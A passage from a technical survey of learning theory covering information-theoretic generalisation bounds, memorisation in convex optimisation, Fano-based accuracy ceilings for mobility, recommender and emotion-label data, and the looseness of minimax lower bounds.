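3. The best choice, t = √(2nI)/σ, gives the bound.

Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 patients and picks the best of 1,024 diagnostic rules. The choice carries at most log 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats of information, and σ is 1/2 for a loss that counts errors. The gap is then at most 5.9 percentage points. With a million rules, it is at most 8.3 points.

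The bound gives no guarantee when the model is a precise function of continuous data. For example, the sample mean of the laboratory's 1,000 measurements has infinite mutual information with them, yet its squared prediction error is 99.9 on those measurements and 100.1 on new ones, a gap of only 0.2.

### Pairs of examples and hidden coins

Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a remedy in 2020. Their setup draws n pairs of examples and flips a fair coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. An observer sees all the pairs and the trained model, and tries to infer the coin flips. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the model carries about the coin flips, given the pairs. It is at most n bits, because each example the model memorises reveals at most one coin flip.

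For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap between training and test loss is at most √(2 CMI/n), where CMI is the conditional mutual information in natural units and n is the number of training examples. If a learner's output depends on only k of its training examples, its CMI is at most k log(2n). For example, a classifier determined by 5 out of 100,000 examples has an average gap of at most 3.5 percentage points. When some classifier in the class makes no errors, CMI gives guarantees close to the best possible.

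### Accurate learners that must memorise

In stochastic convex optimisation, a learner must find a vector that nearly minimises the average of a convex loss over an unknown distribution. If the vectors have length at most 1 and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, stochastic gradient descent achieves an excess risk of ε with about 1/ε² examples in any number of dimensions.

Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, showed that the information bound cannot explain this success. In the hard problem, each sample is a list of d yes-or-no measurements coded as ±1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance between the model and the sample. This is the laboratory's mean estimation problem with binary data, and the sample mean has an excess risk of at most 1/n. For every learner that reaches excess risk ε < 1/54 with m examples, some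 distribution forces the model to carry information of order

d / (ε⁵ m⁶)

up to logarithmic factors. With m fixed, the information grows without limit as d grows, while the true gap stays of order 1/√m or less. The constant in the proof is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem describes growth with dimension and gives no useful number for a realistic problem. Livni adds that noise does not solve the problem. Enough noise to hide the data in high dimensions also ruins the model's accuracy.

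A single example contains up to d bits, so Livni's result does not show that a learner memorises many examples. It left open whether an accurate learner could have a small CMI, which counts examples. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that it cannot when d is at least of order n² log n. For every learner with excess risk ε, there is then a distribution on which its CMI is at least of order 1/ε².

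When the model is the sample mean, training examples become easier to identify as the dimension d grows. Suppose an observer knows the true means, subtracts them from both an example and the model, and scores the example by the inner product of the two differences. With the laboratory's Gaussian data and n = 1,000, a fresh example has an average score of 0 and a training example has one of d/n. Both have a standard deviation of about √(d/n). With 100 quantities, the averages are 0 and 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the scores overlap almost completely. With 100,000 quantities, the averages are 0 and 100 and the standard deviation is 10. A threshold of 50 then identifies almost every training example, and the chance of mistaking even one of 1,000 fresh examples for a training example is about 0.03 percent.

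Attias and colleagues extend this idea to every accurate learner. Their loss is minus the inner product of the model and the sample.

1. An accurate model must point roughly in the direction of the true mean vector.
2. The learner knows this direction only through its samples. A "fingerprinting" lemma, a tool from research on privacy attacks, then shows that some distribution makes the scores of the n training examples add up to at least order ε. Here the score is a weighted version of the inner product above.
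3. A fresh example is independent of the model. In high dimensions, all n fresh scores stay below a threshold of order ε/n with high probability.
4. The squared scores of the training examples add up to at most order ε⁴, so a few examples cannot account for the whole total. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least about ε²/ε⁴ = 1/ε² training examples exceed the threshold.

When only the training example in a pair exceeds the threshold, an observer can infer that pair's coin. The observer can use the same scores to identify order 1/ε² training examples with constant probability, while keeping the chance of wrongly identifying any other example as small as desired if d is large enough. A learner that uses the minimum number of examples, about 1/ε², must therefore memorise a constant fraction of them, up to logarithmic factors.

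The count cannot be improved, because a learner with more data than it needs can train on a random subset of about 1/ε² examples, which keeps its CMI at that order. If the loss is strongly convex, as in Livni's problem, the number of examples needed and the number memorised both fall to order 1/ε.

For these problems, the CMI guarantee is vacuous even though learning succeeds. For convex losses the guarantee is √(8 CMI/n), which doesn't shrink as n grows because CMI is proportional to n. Measuring the information about each coin separately often gives tighter guarantees, but here it leads to the same lower bound. The result also rules out learners that reach the best accuracy while depending on only a fixed number k of examples, because their CMI is at most k log(2n).

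The theorem has strong assumptions. It lets the distribution depend on the learner, requires the observer to know the distribution, and requires n² log n dimensions, which is about 7 million for 1,000 examples. *On Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that fewer dimensions suffice for problems that measure length by an ℓp norm with 1 ≤ p < 2 (ordinary length is p = 2). In these problems, a learner with the best possible accuracy, of order 1/√n, is traceable on order n examples once d is a large enough multiple of n, where the multiple depends on the permitted rate of false accusations.

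*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) uses a strong data-processing inequality, under which a model contains at most a fraction ρ < 1 as much information about a fresh example as about its training set. If accuracy requires one unit of information about a fresh example, the model must therefore contain at least 1/ρ units about its training set. If at most a fraction τ of that concerns the truth itself, at least (1 − τ)/ρ units are about the particular examples. With ρ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5, that is 50 units. This memorisation has a different cause from the storage of facts that appear once in the training text, because here the learner needs only the overall pattern.

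### From a successful observer to a bound on information

Attias and colleagues bound the CMI by counting the pairs that an observer can tell apart. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) uses a version of Fano's inequality that allows near misses, so it also covers observers that sometimes make mistakes.

1. Guess the coins from the observer's answers, and flip a new coin for each of the 500 undecided pairs. The guess has about 250 errors and almost never more than 300.
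2. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of coin results, and fewer than 2⁸⁸² of them differ from any given string in at most 300 places.
3. By Fano's inequality, the model carries at least about 1,000 − 882 − 1 = 117 bits about the coins.

The guarantee √(2 CMI/n) is then at least 0.40. Since this observer never errs, a direct count gives 500 bits. Fano's inequality is more general but gives a much weaker bound here.

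Sefidgaran and colleagues also use the argument in reverse. If a learner's CMI grows more slowly than n, no observer can reliably identify a fixed fraction of its training examples without also mistaking fresh examples for training examples. For example, if an observer flags at least half of the training examples with probability 90 percent, their theorem implies that, for large n, it also flags about 29 percent of the fresh examples with probability at least 22.5 percent.

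Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) strengthen this conclusion in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*. Under the same assumption, such an observer must, in the limit, flag 49 percent of the fresh examples with probability at least 90 percent. It therefore does almost as well on examples the learner never saw.

Their proof uses the comparison with luck from the general form of Fano's method, counting a guess with at most b wrong coins as a success. The Fano step is a special case of this comparison with an unnecessary log 2 term, which matters most when the CMI is small. For example, the probability of guessing at least 600 of 1,000 coins correctly by luck is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the model carries 0.01 natural units of information about the coins, the Fano step limits the chance of success to 3.1 percent, and the direct comparison limits it to 0.07 percent.

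Their theorem makes no assumption about the loss, but it applies only to learners with low CMI. Proving that a learner must have high CMI still requires a result like that of Attias and colleagues.

### Replacing the model with a compressed one

Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that the vacuous guarantee comes from measuring the information in the exact model. Their remedy is to measure it in a blurred copy:

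1. Project the model onto a few random directions.
2. Add noise to the result, which limits how much it can reveal about the coins.
3. Map it back to the original space, and add a correction for the difference between the two models' gaps.

In the problem of Attias and colleagues, the loss is an inner product, and random projections preserve inner products on average. The correction is therefore small, and a single random direction is enough to prove that the gap is at most 8/√n for every learner and distribution. This bound is about 0.25 for 1,000 examples and 0.008 for a million. The result shows that the information-based method can work here after all, but the guarantee is not new. As Livni notes, standard arguments already give a bound of order 1/√n for such simple losses.

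The blurred model also avoids memorisation. With 500 log n random directions, its average gap differs from the original's by order 1/n, and its CMI is at most about 660 log n. For a million examples, that bound is about 13,000 bits, out of a maximum of one million. The reversed Fano argument then implies that no observer can reliably trace a fixed fraction of the examples without false accusations, whatever the distribution.

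A small generalisation gap alone would prove little, because a model chosen before seeing any data has no gap on average and retains nothing about the data. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore also prove a version in which the expected loss on new examples stays close to the original's. They conclude that good generalisation does not require memorisation.

The two theorems are compatible because the blurred model can lie outside the unit ball. Its average squared length grows like the original dimension divided by the number of random directions. For 1,000 examples in 7 million dimensions, that is about 2,000, whereas the original problem allows at most 1. Attias and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds for learners that may return vectors of any length, if the loss penalises distance outside the ball. Memorisation is thus unavoidable in their problems when long vectors are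 forbidden or penalised, but the blurred model shows that it can be avoided when they are allowed without penalty.

### Training data as a compressed description

*Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) treats the training set as a compressed description of the true distribution, with sampling as the encoder and the learner as the decoder. The information must then be large enough for the learner to decode that description.

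The analysis divides the input space into regions to match the mathematics of compression. It picks k regions at random, and a sampling strategy collects n examples from them. If each example takes b bits to store, the compression rate is bn/k. The distortion is the learned model's error on the selected regions. In the limit of large k, the smallest rate that achieves a given error equals the least information the training set must carry about a region for the learner to reach that error.

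For finite k, compression theory adds a correction for chance. The minimum rate is approximately

R + √(V/k) × z

where R is the limiting rate, V is the variance of the description length needed and z depends on the permitted probability of failure. With R = 1 bit, V = 1, k = 100 and a 1 percent failure rate, z is 2.33 and the minimum rate is about 1.23 bits.

Sugiyama and Uchida adapt the lower bounds in this theory. Their bounds on the number of examples and the error have separate terms for the learner's overfitting and for the mismatch between its built-in preferences and the task. The overfitting term is related to the information measures in the generalisation bounds above.

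Unlike a minimax bound, each of these bounds concerns one fixed learner with its best sampling strategy, which may choose examples actively. The theory assumes that the error is bounded, that learning all the regions together is at least as efficient as learning them one by one, and that some strategy attains the optimal rate exactly. The error excludes regions that were not randomly selected, so for finite k the bounds do not cover mistakes on kinds of input the learner had no opportunity to sample.

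## The accuracy ceiling of a particular dataset

People who train models usually have one dataset and want to know how accurate any model could be on it. The bounds so far instead average over all the datasets that a problem might have produced. We can make a bound more specific to the data in hand by taking the inputs as given, or by taking the true distribution of outcomes as given and calculating how much of it is noise.

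### What the bound takes as given

No lower bound can hold for a single dataset, because a lucky guess could equal the true vector of means and have zero error. The minimax risk of 0.1 is an average over samples, and the error of the sample mean varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.014.

A fixed-design bound takes the inputs as given and averages only over the noise in the outcomes. Suppose the laboratory has measured 99 of its quantities 1,000 times each and the last one only 10 times. The minimax risk for this design is 99/1,000 + 1/10 = 0.199, about twice the usual value. If the laboratory had never measured the last quantity, every estimator would have unlimited worst-case error. Candès and Davenport's bound for sparse regression is also a fixed-design bound, because it holds for each known matrix X.

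The effect of the design matrix X depends on the noise. *On the well-spread property and its relation to linear regression* (Chen and d'Orsi, 2022) studies noisy measurements of Xθ in which each error has size at most 1 with probability α and may otherwise be enormous. Known algorithms succeed if X is "well-spread", meaning that no combination of its columns is concentrated on a few rows. Chen and d'Orsi use Fano's method to show that for some less well-spread matrices, no estimator has bounded error, however many measurements there are.

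1. They choose many candidate vectors θ for which Xθ is almost zero outside a small set of rows. The data can distinguish these candidates only through those rows.
2. They choose noise whose distribution hardly changes when it is shifted, so the KL divergences between candidates are small.
3. They multiply the candidates and the noise by the same large factor. The divergences stay the same, but the distances between candidates grow without limit.

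Under ordinary Gaussian noise, these matrices would be as good as any others of the same size, because their columns are orthogonal and equally long. With 100 coefficients and α = 0.1, the known algorithms need every combination of columns to keep a constant share of its length after any 10,000 rows are removed, ignoring constant factors. The bad matrices have this property only when about 1,000 rows or fewer are removed. Nobody knows whether estimation is possible for every matrix whose limit is between 1,000 and 10,000 rows.

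A fixed-design bound on the error at the observed inputs does not apply to the error at new inputs. Raskutti and colleagues treat the two errors separately in their work on sums of smooth functions, and their lower bound is on the error at new inputs drawn from the whole distribution.

An entropy bound takes the true distribution of outcomes as given and allows the learner unlimited data. The only remaining error is the Bayes error, so the accuracy ceiling is 1 minus the Bayes error.

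### From entropy to a maximum accuracy

Suppose we want to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a person's next location, from the history so far. The best prediction is the most likely outcome, and its probability π is the best possible accuracy for that history. If we knew π for every history, we could average it to get the overall ceiling, but the entropy of the next outcome given the history is often easier to estimate. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, derive a ceiling from this entropy as follows.

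1. If there are C possible outcomes, the exact form of Fano's inequality limits the entropy for each history to at most F(π) = h(π) + (1 − π) log₂(C − 1), where h is the binary entropy.
2. Because F is concave, the average of F(π) over histories is at most F(Π), where Π is the average of π, the best overall accuracy.
3. F falls as π rises from 1/C to 1. The entropy H is at most F(Π), so Π is at most the value that solves H = F(Π).

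Entropy H also sets a floor on the best accuracy π. H is an average of −log₂ probabilities, none of which is smaller than −log₂ π, so π is at least 2^(−H). Xu, Ding and Li (2026) prove this in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*. The best accuracy therefore lies between this floor and the Fano ceiling. The table shows both for an entropy of 2 bits.

| Possible outcomes | Floor | Fano ceiling |
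|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 25% | 66% |
| 100 | 25% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 86% |

Suppose the outcome has 2 bits of entropy. If there are four possible outcomes, 2 bits is the maximum, so all four must be equally likely and the best accuracy is exactly 25 percent. If there are 1,000, four of them may be equally likely and the rest never occur, which again allows only 25 percent. But one outcome may instead have a probability of 86 percent and each of the others 0.014 percent, which allows 86 percent accuracy. Entropy alone therefore does not determine the best possible accuracy.

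Entropy does determine the lowest possible expected log loss, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. In *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, Catt (2026) writes the expected log loss as the conditional entropy plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast. In the example above, the lowest expected log loss is 2 bits for both distributions.

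All these limits depend on what the forecaster knows and how far ahead the forecast looks. Extra inputs can raise a ceiling. In Catt's example, a series has a 12-step seasonal cycle and the forecaster sees only the current value. That value can reduce the log loss by at most 0.14 nats one step ahead, almost nothing six steps ahead and 0.49 nats twelve steps ahead.

### The 93 percent ceiling for human movement

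The best-known ceiling of this kind comes from *Limits of predictability in human mobility* (Song et al., 2010), which used three months of phone records for about 50,000 people. Each call identified a nearby cell tower, and the task was to predict the tower for the next hour. For most users, the records gave a location in at least a fifth of the hours.

Song and colleagues estimated the entropy using an idea from data compression. At each position in a user's sequence, they found the length of the shortest string starting there that had not occurred earlier. The average of these lengths, Λ, is large for regular sequences because they repeat long strings. For a sequence of t entries, the entropy estimate is log₂(t)/Λ bits. They then solved the Fano equation, with C equal to the number of towers the user had visited, and found a ceiling of about 93 percent for most users. The ceiling hardly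 varied among people whose typical range was more than 10 kilometres.

For a user with 50 towers, a ceiling of 93 percent corresponds to an entropy of about 0.76 bits. If the record covered all 2,160 hours of three months, the shortest new string would have to average 14.6 hours. The same entropy guarantees only that the best predictor is right at least 59 percent of the time, so the calculation rules out accuracy above 93 percent without showing that any predictor can come close to it. A typical user spent about 60 percent of the time at the two most visited towers.

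Xu and colleagues print the entropy estimate with a natural logarithm but the Fano equation with base-2 logarithms. Combining the two formulas as printed understates the entropy by 31 percent. For an entropy of 2 bits and 10 outcomes, this mistake raises the calculated ceiling from 66 to 79 percent.

Much of the high figure comes from people staying where they are. Suppose someone moves in one hour out of ten and then picks one of ten other places at random. The best forecast of their location in the next hour is right 90 percent of the time, but the best forecast of the next new place is right only 10 percent of the time. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) removed this effect by predicting the next place a person moves to instead of their location at the next time step, and found a ceiling of about 71 percent. *Examining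 the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that Cuttone, Lehmann and González later obtained 65 percent with the same data and methods.

The ceiling also depends on the time step and the size of a "place". Kulkarni and colleagues list ceilings that Smith and colleagues computed in 2014 from location records collected over 36 months. With five-minute steps, the ceiling was 93 to 95 percent for places 350 metres across and 81 to 86 percent for places 100 metres across. With one-hour steps and places 350 metres across, it was 74 to 78 percent.

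Smith and colleagues also questioned the number of candidates, C, because nobody can go from one place to every other place they have ever visited within five minutes. They set C to the largest number of different places to which a person had moved directly from any one place. In the 2-bit example, reducing C from 1,000 to 10 lowers the ceiling from 86 to 66 percent. On their data, the change lowered some ceilings by more than 30 percent. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites the result as a tighter bound of 81 to 85 percent. However, a short record may not include every move a person might make, which would make both C and the ceiling too low.

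### Predictors that beat the ceiling

A ceiling limits expected accuracy, so a predictor can exceed it by luck on a small test. If the ceiling is 66 percent, the best possible predictor scores 75 or more on a 100-question test about one time in 30. On 10,000 questions, it would almost never score above 68 percent. A large excess on a large test means something in the calculation is wrong.

In a 2013 study by Lu and colleagues of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, a simple model that used only the current location was right 91 percent of the time, above the estimated ceiling of 88 percent. Kulkarni and colleagues cite this study and also tested several kinds of model on three other datasets. The table compares the claimed ceiling with the best of the Markov chains they tabulate, which use the last two or three places, and with the best recurrent neural network, which can use a longer history.

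| Dataset | Estimated entropy | Claimed ceiling | Markov chain | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivaMov (Lyon) | 6.63 bits | 50% | 47% | 76% |
| Nokia (Lake Geneva) | 5.08 bits | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| GeoLife (Beijing) | 7.77 bits | 43% | 40% | 70% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the entropy estimates are too high. They find that the mutual information between two places in a sequence falls slowly, as a power law, with the distance between them. The compression method breaks the sequence into short strings, so it misses these long-range regularities and counts them as randomness. Another compression scheme gave lower entropies on the same data, which would raise the accuracy ceilings.

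They also blame the assumption that movement has a short memory. Fano's inequality doesn't make that assumption, so the problem lies in the inputs to the formula. Part of the excess may come from comparing a single ceiling for each whole dataset with accuracy averaged over individuals.

Short records can make the estimated ceiling too high or too low. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *A refined maximum predictability for next location prediction with fusion knowledge*, consider a delivery round that alternates between a depot and a new address: depot, A, depot, B, depot, C, depot, D. The standard method, which is based on compression, gives a ceiling of 37 percent, but a predictor that guesses the depot at every second stop is right at least half the time. The method misses this pattern because it detects only exact repeats and has just eight stops to search. Huang and colleagues instead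 attribute the low figure to leaving out the time of day, but the order of the stops is enough to reveal the pattern.

The opposite error occurs if we estimate the entropy from the observed frequency of each move. In the sequence A, B, C, D, E, every place has at most one recorded successor, so the estimated entropy is zero and the ceiling is 100 percent, even though no place repeats.

Huang and colleagues propose a repair that combines several estimates. They group a person's trips by the previous place, by the time, by both or by neither. In groups where no destination recurs often enough, they assume the best accuracy is one divided by the number of places visited. For the other groups, they use the Fano ceiling. They then take the grouping with the highest accuracy.

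On 2,200 simulated sequences with known ceilings, the method's average error was 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for the standard method and 48 for the method based on move frequencies. On real data, the average repaired ceilings were above the accuracy of the best model trained in the study.

| Dataset | Repaired ceiling | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Foursquare, New York | 41% | 25% |
| Foursquare, Tokyo | 28% | 21% |
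| Foursquare, Porto Alegre | 43% | 27% |
| GeoLife, Beijing | 67% | 56% |

Adding the time of the next visit to the inputs raised the ceilings by one to four points. The corrected figure is an estimate, not a proven limit, because it is based on only the latest place and time and depends on a chosen threshold for what counts as a repeat. A model that finds longer patterns could exceed it.

### Large catalogues

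Recommender systems predict which item a user will choose next, often from a catalogue of thousands. The number of candidates is hard to define because it could be the whole catalogue, the items that a search step retrieves or the sample used in a test. With 2 bits of entropy, the Fano ceiling is 91 percent for a catalogue of 211,397 items, the largest that Xu, Ding and Li use.

Xu, Ding and Li test this dependence in a simulation in which users switch between groups of favourite items. They enlarge the catalogue while adjusting the noise to keep the best achievable accuracy the same. The Fano estimate still rises with the catalogue, and for large catalogues it is far above the true value. In a second simulation, users occasionally replace their favourite items, and the Fano estimate has a typical error of 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is largest when the true accuracy is low. Counting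 only items that have followed the current one reduces the typical error to 0.201.

They instead use the floor, 2^(−H), which doesn't require a count of candidates. Its typical error in the same simulation is 0.078. They also ranked 11 real datasets by this estimate and by the accuracy of the best of 18 recommender models. The rank correlation was 0.914, compared with 0.864 for the Fano estimate. With only 11 datasets, small changes in rank could account for the difference.

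The formula is a lower bound on the best accuracy, so a good model can exceed it. The formula may help rank datasets by difficulty, but a model that matches it may still have room to improve. The theorem concerns the true entropy, but the experiments use a different measure, sample entropy, which is based on how often patterns that match so far continue to match.

In the comparison with real models, Xu, Ding and Li count a prediction as correct if the chosen item is among the model's top 20 suggestions, but the formula is for a single guess. On three of the datasets, the best model never put the right item first. The review by Xu and colleagues gives a version of the Fano ceiling for lists of ℓ suggestions, which allows for log₂ ℓ bits of remaining uncertainty after a success. For 20 suggestions, that is 4.3 bits, so any dataset with lower entropy has a ceiling of 100 percent.

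### Labels on which people disagree

When several people label the same item, their disagreement gives direct evidence of the Bayes error. Any accuracy ceiling based on it must specify which label counts as correct. Suppose 60 percent of annotators would call a comment angry and 40 percent would call it sad. A model that predicts the label of a randomly chosen annotator must be wrong at least 40 percent of the time on this comment. If the target is instead the majority vote of a very large panel, the label is almost always "angry", so the minimum error is close to zero.

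*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) computes such limits item by item. If the annotators' true label probabilities for an item are known, the smallest possible error is 1 minus the largest probability, and Fano's inequality is unnecessary. For yes-or-no labels, the Fano bound for a single item equals this value.

Applying Fano's inequality to each item separately also avoids the looser bound that comes from averaging the entropies first. Suppose annotators split evenly on half the items and agree completely on the rest. The average entropy is 0.5 bits, which gives a minimum error of 11 percent. Applying the inequality to each item gives 50 percent on the first half and zero on the second, for the correct average of 25 percent.

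Most datasets have few annotators per item, so the average minority share underestimates the minimum error. Suppose people are evenly split on an item, so the true minimum error is 50 percent. If three of them label it, all three agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise the vote is two to one. The average minority share is then 25 percent, half the true value. With 100 annotators, it would be 46 percent.

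Inoshita studies this problem with GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with 27 emotion labels plus "neutral" and an average of 3.4 annotators per comment. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the minimum error estimated from the raw vote shares is 25.8 percent. An estimator that corrects strongly for the small number of annotators gives 39.1 percent. A widely used classifier has an error rate of 38.8 percent, which leaves considerable room for improvement under the first estimate but is already slightly below the minimum under the second.

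Annotators disagree partly because the text is ambiguous and partly because they sometimes click the wrong label. Inoshita models each annotator as sometimes giving an answer unrelated to the item and removes the disagreement this causes. This correction lowers the minimum error calculated from the raw vote shares to 19.7 percent. Inoshita also estimates the limit from one group of annotators and scores the classifier against another group's labels, so that the limit is not tested on the labels that produced it.

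Depending on these choices, the share of the classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranges from 38 to 103 percent. A share above 100 percent is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that an estimate is wrong. The only claim that holds under all the checks, including different smoothing settings and ways of splitting the annotators, is that at least about 33 percent of the errors are unavoidable. That figure applies to predicting these annotators' labels from the text alone, so a model that also used a recording of the speaker's voice could do better without contradicting the bound. The range narrows with more annotators. It is about 5 percentage points wide for BRIGHTER, a dataset with 8.5 annotators per item, and 10 points wide for GoEmotions with four broad classes.

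Direct estimates of the Bayes error do not require an entropy calculation. For two classes, the method that Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2023 averages the estimated probability of the less likely class over all items. It requires no inversion and does not depend on the number of candidates. However, the estimate is accurate only if the probabilities are, and with three annotators it has the same bias as the raw vote shares. For yes-or-no decisions about each emotion in GoEmotions, Inoshita finds a minimum error of 2.7 percent with the direct method, 3.7 percent with the corrected estimate, and 11.2 percent with the strongest correction.

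A model's own confidence scores could replace the annotators' votes, but the resulting estimate of the Bayes error can be wrong even if the model is calibrated. Suppose half the items in a dataset are positive and a perfect classifier exists. A model that gives every item a probability of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, yet the direct method would give a Bayes error of 50 percent when the true value is zero. Ushio and colleagues, who extended the method in 2026, also conclude that calibration alone is not enough.

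## Loose constants and confidence levels

The accuracy ceilings in the last section were unreliable because researchers had to estimate the entropy. Minimax bounds don't require such an estimate, but their constants can be far too small. The table compares the earlier bounds for the laboratory example with the true minimax risk of 0.1.

| Method | Lower bound | Too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
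| Two points | 0.0000625 | 1,600 |
| Fano, ball packing | 0.0021 | 47 |
| Assouad | 0.00625 | 16 |

### Where the factors go

The two-point bound is too small by a factor of 100 because it covers one dimension out of 100. The remaining factor of 16 is the same as Assouad's, since Assouad's method repeats the two-point argument for each of the 100 means. Each mean is either +a or −a, and the proof asks for its sign. We can undo the losses one at a time:

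| Calculation for the 100 means | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Pinsker's inequality, original choice of a | 0.00625 |
| Pinsker's inequality, best choice of a | 0.0074 |
| Exact error of the best test, best choice of a | 0.017 |
| Exact Bayes risk when each mean is +a or −a, best choice of a | 0.048 |
| Exact Bayes risk under a very wide Gaussian prior | 0.1 |

Pinsker's inequality and the choice of a together loosen the bound by a factor of 2.7. Markov's inequality loosens it by another factor of 2.9, because the proof takes the squared error to be a² when the sign is wrong and zero when it is right. The best estimator for this prior, the posterior mean, lies strictly between −a and +a, so it has some error in either case. The last factor of 2.1 comes from the prior, because a learner who knows that every mean is +a or −a has an easier problem than one who knows nothing.

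The last row of the table comes from the exact formula for the Bayes risk, sd/(1 + sn), rather than from a test. The risk approaches d/n = 0.1 as the prior variance s grows. The formula is available because a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise give a simple posterior. For most problems we have no such formula, so we use tests instead.

Fano's bound is loose for other reasons. Let η be half the smallest distance between two candidates, so the bound is η² times a guaranteed probability of error. If we ignore the log 2 term, the guarantee falls linearly in η² and reaches zero at η² = d log 2/(8n), which is 0.0087 for the laboratory. The product is largest at half that value of η², where the guarantee is also half its greatest value, so the bound is 4 times smaller than the product of the two factors' greatest values.

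Packing loosens the bound by another factor of 4, because the proof rounds the estimate to the nearest candidate. Duchi and Wainwright's continuous version avoids the rounding. The remaining factor of 2.9 comes from using a ball only twice as wide as the tolerated error and from bounding the information by the distance to the ball's centre. The three factors multiply to 46, which is the gap in high dimensions.

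The log 2 term matters only in low dimensions. It lowers the best bound by 75 percent for two means, 19 percent for 10 and 2 percent for 100.

### Weak and strong converses

The first factor of 4 reflects a weakness in Fano's inequality. In the group-testing example, 10 of 1,000 people are infected, and Fano's inequality shows that identifying them with at most 5 percent error takes at least 73 tests. But 73 yes-or-no tests have only 2⁷³ possible outcomes, and there are about 2^77.8 possible sets of infected people, so the laboratory can name the right set at most 3.6 percent of the time. The true error with 73 tests is therefore at least 96 percent, while Fano's inequality guarantees only about 5 percent.

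Information theorists call an impossibility theorem a converse, and Scarlett and Cevher also use the word for lower bounds in statistics. When the amount of data is below some threshold, a weak converse shows that the error probability cannot vanish, and a strong converse shows that it tends to one as the problem grows.

Venkataramanan and Johnson (2018), in *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing*, obtain strong converses by replacing Fano's inequality with a binary test, a method from the theory of communication channels. The test decides whether a dataset came from the stated candidate or from a reference distribution Q. Let r be the ratio of the data's density under the true candidate to its density under Q, and let γ be any positive number.

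1. On datasets where r is at most γ, the learner's probability of success is at most γ times what it would be on ghost data. With M equally likely candidates, that is at most γ/M.
2. On the other datasets, the learner may always succeed.

Adding the two cases gives

success probability ≤ γ/M + P(r > γ)

For the laboratory's packing, M is 2¹⁰⁰, or about e^69.3. At the separation used in the Fano proof, log r is Gaussian with mean at most 34 and standard deviation at most 8.2. With γ = e^61, the first term is about 0.02 percent and the second at most 0.05 percent. The best test is therefore wrong more than 99.9 percent of the time, whereas Fano's inequality guarantees only that it is wrong at least 50 percent of the time. Moving the candidates farther apart then raises the lower bound on the risk from 0.0021 to about 0.0058. In high dimensions the improvement approaches the full factor of 4.

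Fano's inequality cannot prove a strong converse, meaning that the error tends to one, because it depends only on the average of log r. Data that reveal the true candidate half the time and nothing otherwise can have the same average, and no strong converse holds for them. With many independent samples, log r usually stays close to its average, which makes the error tend to one.

For problems where P(r > γ) is awkward to compute, Venkataramanan and Johnson bound it with the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of r instead of its logarithm. Choosing the best γ then gives, for every λ > 0,

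error ≥ 1 − (1 + λ) (λM)^(−λ/(1+λ)) × [average over candidates of exp(λD)]^(1/(1+λ))

where D is the Rényi divergence of order 1 + λ between the candidate and the reference. For Gaussian data it equals (1 + λ) times the KL divergence. In the laboratory example, λ = 0.43 gives an error of at least 99.6 percent, slightly less than the direct calculation.

Venkataramanan and Johnson keep the packing that Candès and Davenport used for sparse regression, change only the argument about the test, and obtain a lower bound on the squared error that is larger by a factor close to 8. Fano's inequality with pure noise as the reference would already double the earlier constant, and the strong converse supplies the remaining factor of 4. The rate stays the same, so for expected loss the gain is only a constant factor.

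### What an expected loss hides

From here on, δ is the probability of failure we are willing to accept. The expected loss can be small even when the loss is occasionally very large.

Suppose a measurement is 0 except for a one-in-a-million chance of being +1,000 or −1,000, each equally likely. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With 1,000 measurements, the expected squared error of the sample mean is 0.001, the same as for Gaussian data with that variance. But about one time in a thousand, the data include an extreme value, and the sample mean is then off by 1. Its squared error is also 1, which is 1,000 times the average.

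A rare value of size σ√(n/δ) that appears in the sample with probability about δ produces a squared error of σ²/(nδ) in the sample mean. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, cite Catoni's precise version of this result. For every δ up to 1/e, there is a distribution with variance σ² for which the sample mean's squared error exceeds σ²/(enδ) with probability at least δ.

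The median-of-means estimator does much better. It splits the data into k groups, averages each group and returns the median of the averages.

1. The average of a group of n/k measurements has variance σ²k/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, its squared error exceeds 4σ²k/n with probability at most 1/4.
2. The median can have an error that large only if at least half the groups do. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−k/8).
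3. With k = 8 log(1/δ), the squared error is at most 32σ² log(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 1,000 measurements with variance 1 and δ = 0.001, 56 groups give a squared error of at most about 0.24. With δ = 0.000001, 111 groups give at most 0.44, while the sample mean's squared error can exceed 368 by Catoni's result. In the example with the rare extreme values, a single outlier affects only one group, so the median stays at 0. The drawback is that the user must choose the confidence level in advance, because the number of groups depends on δ.

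### Minimax quantiles

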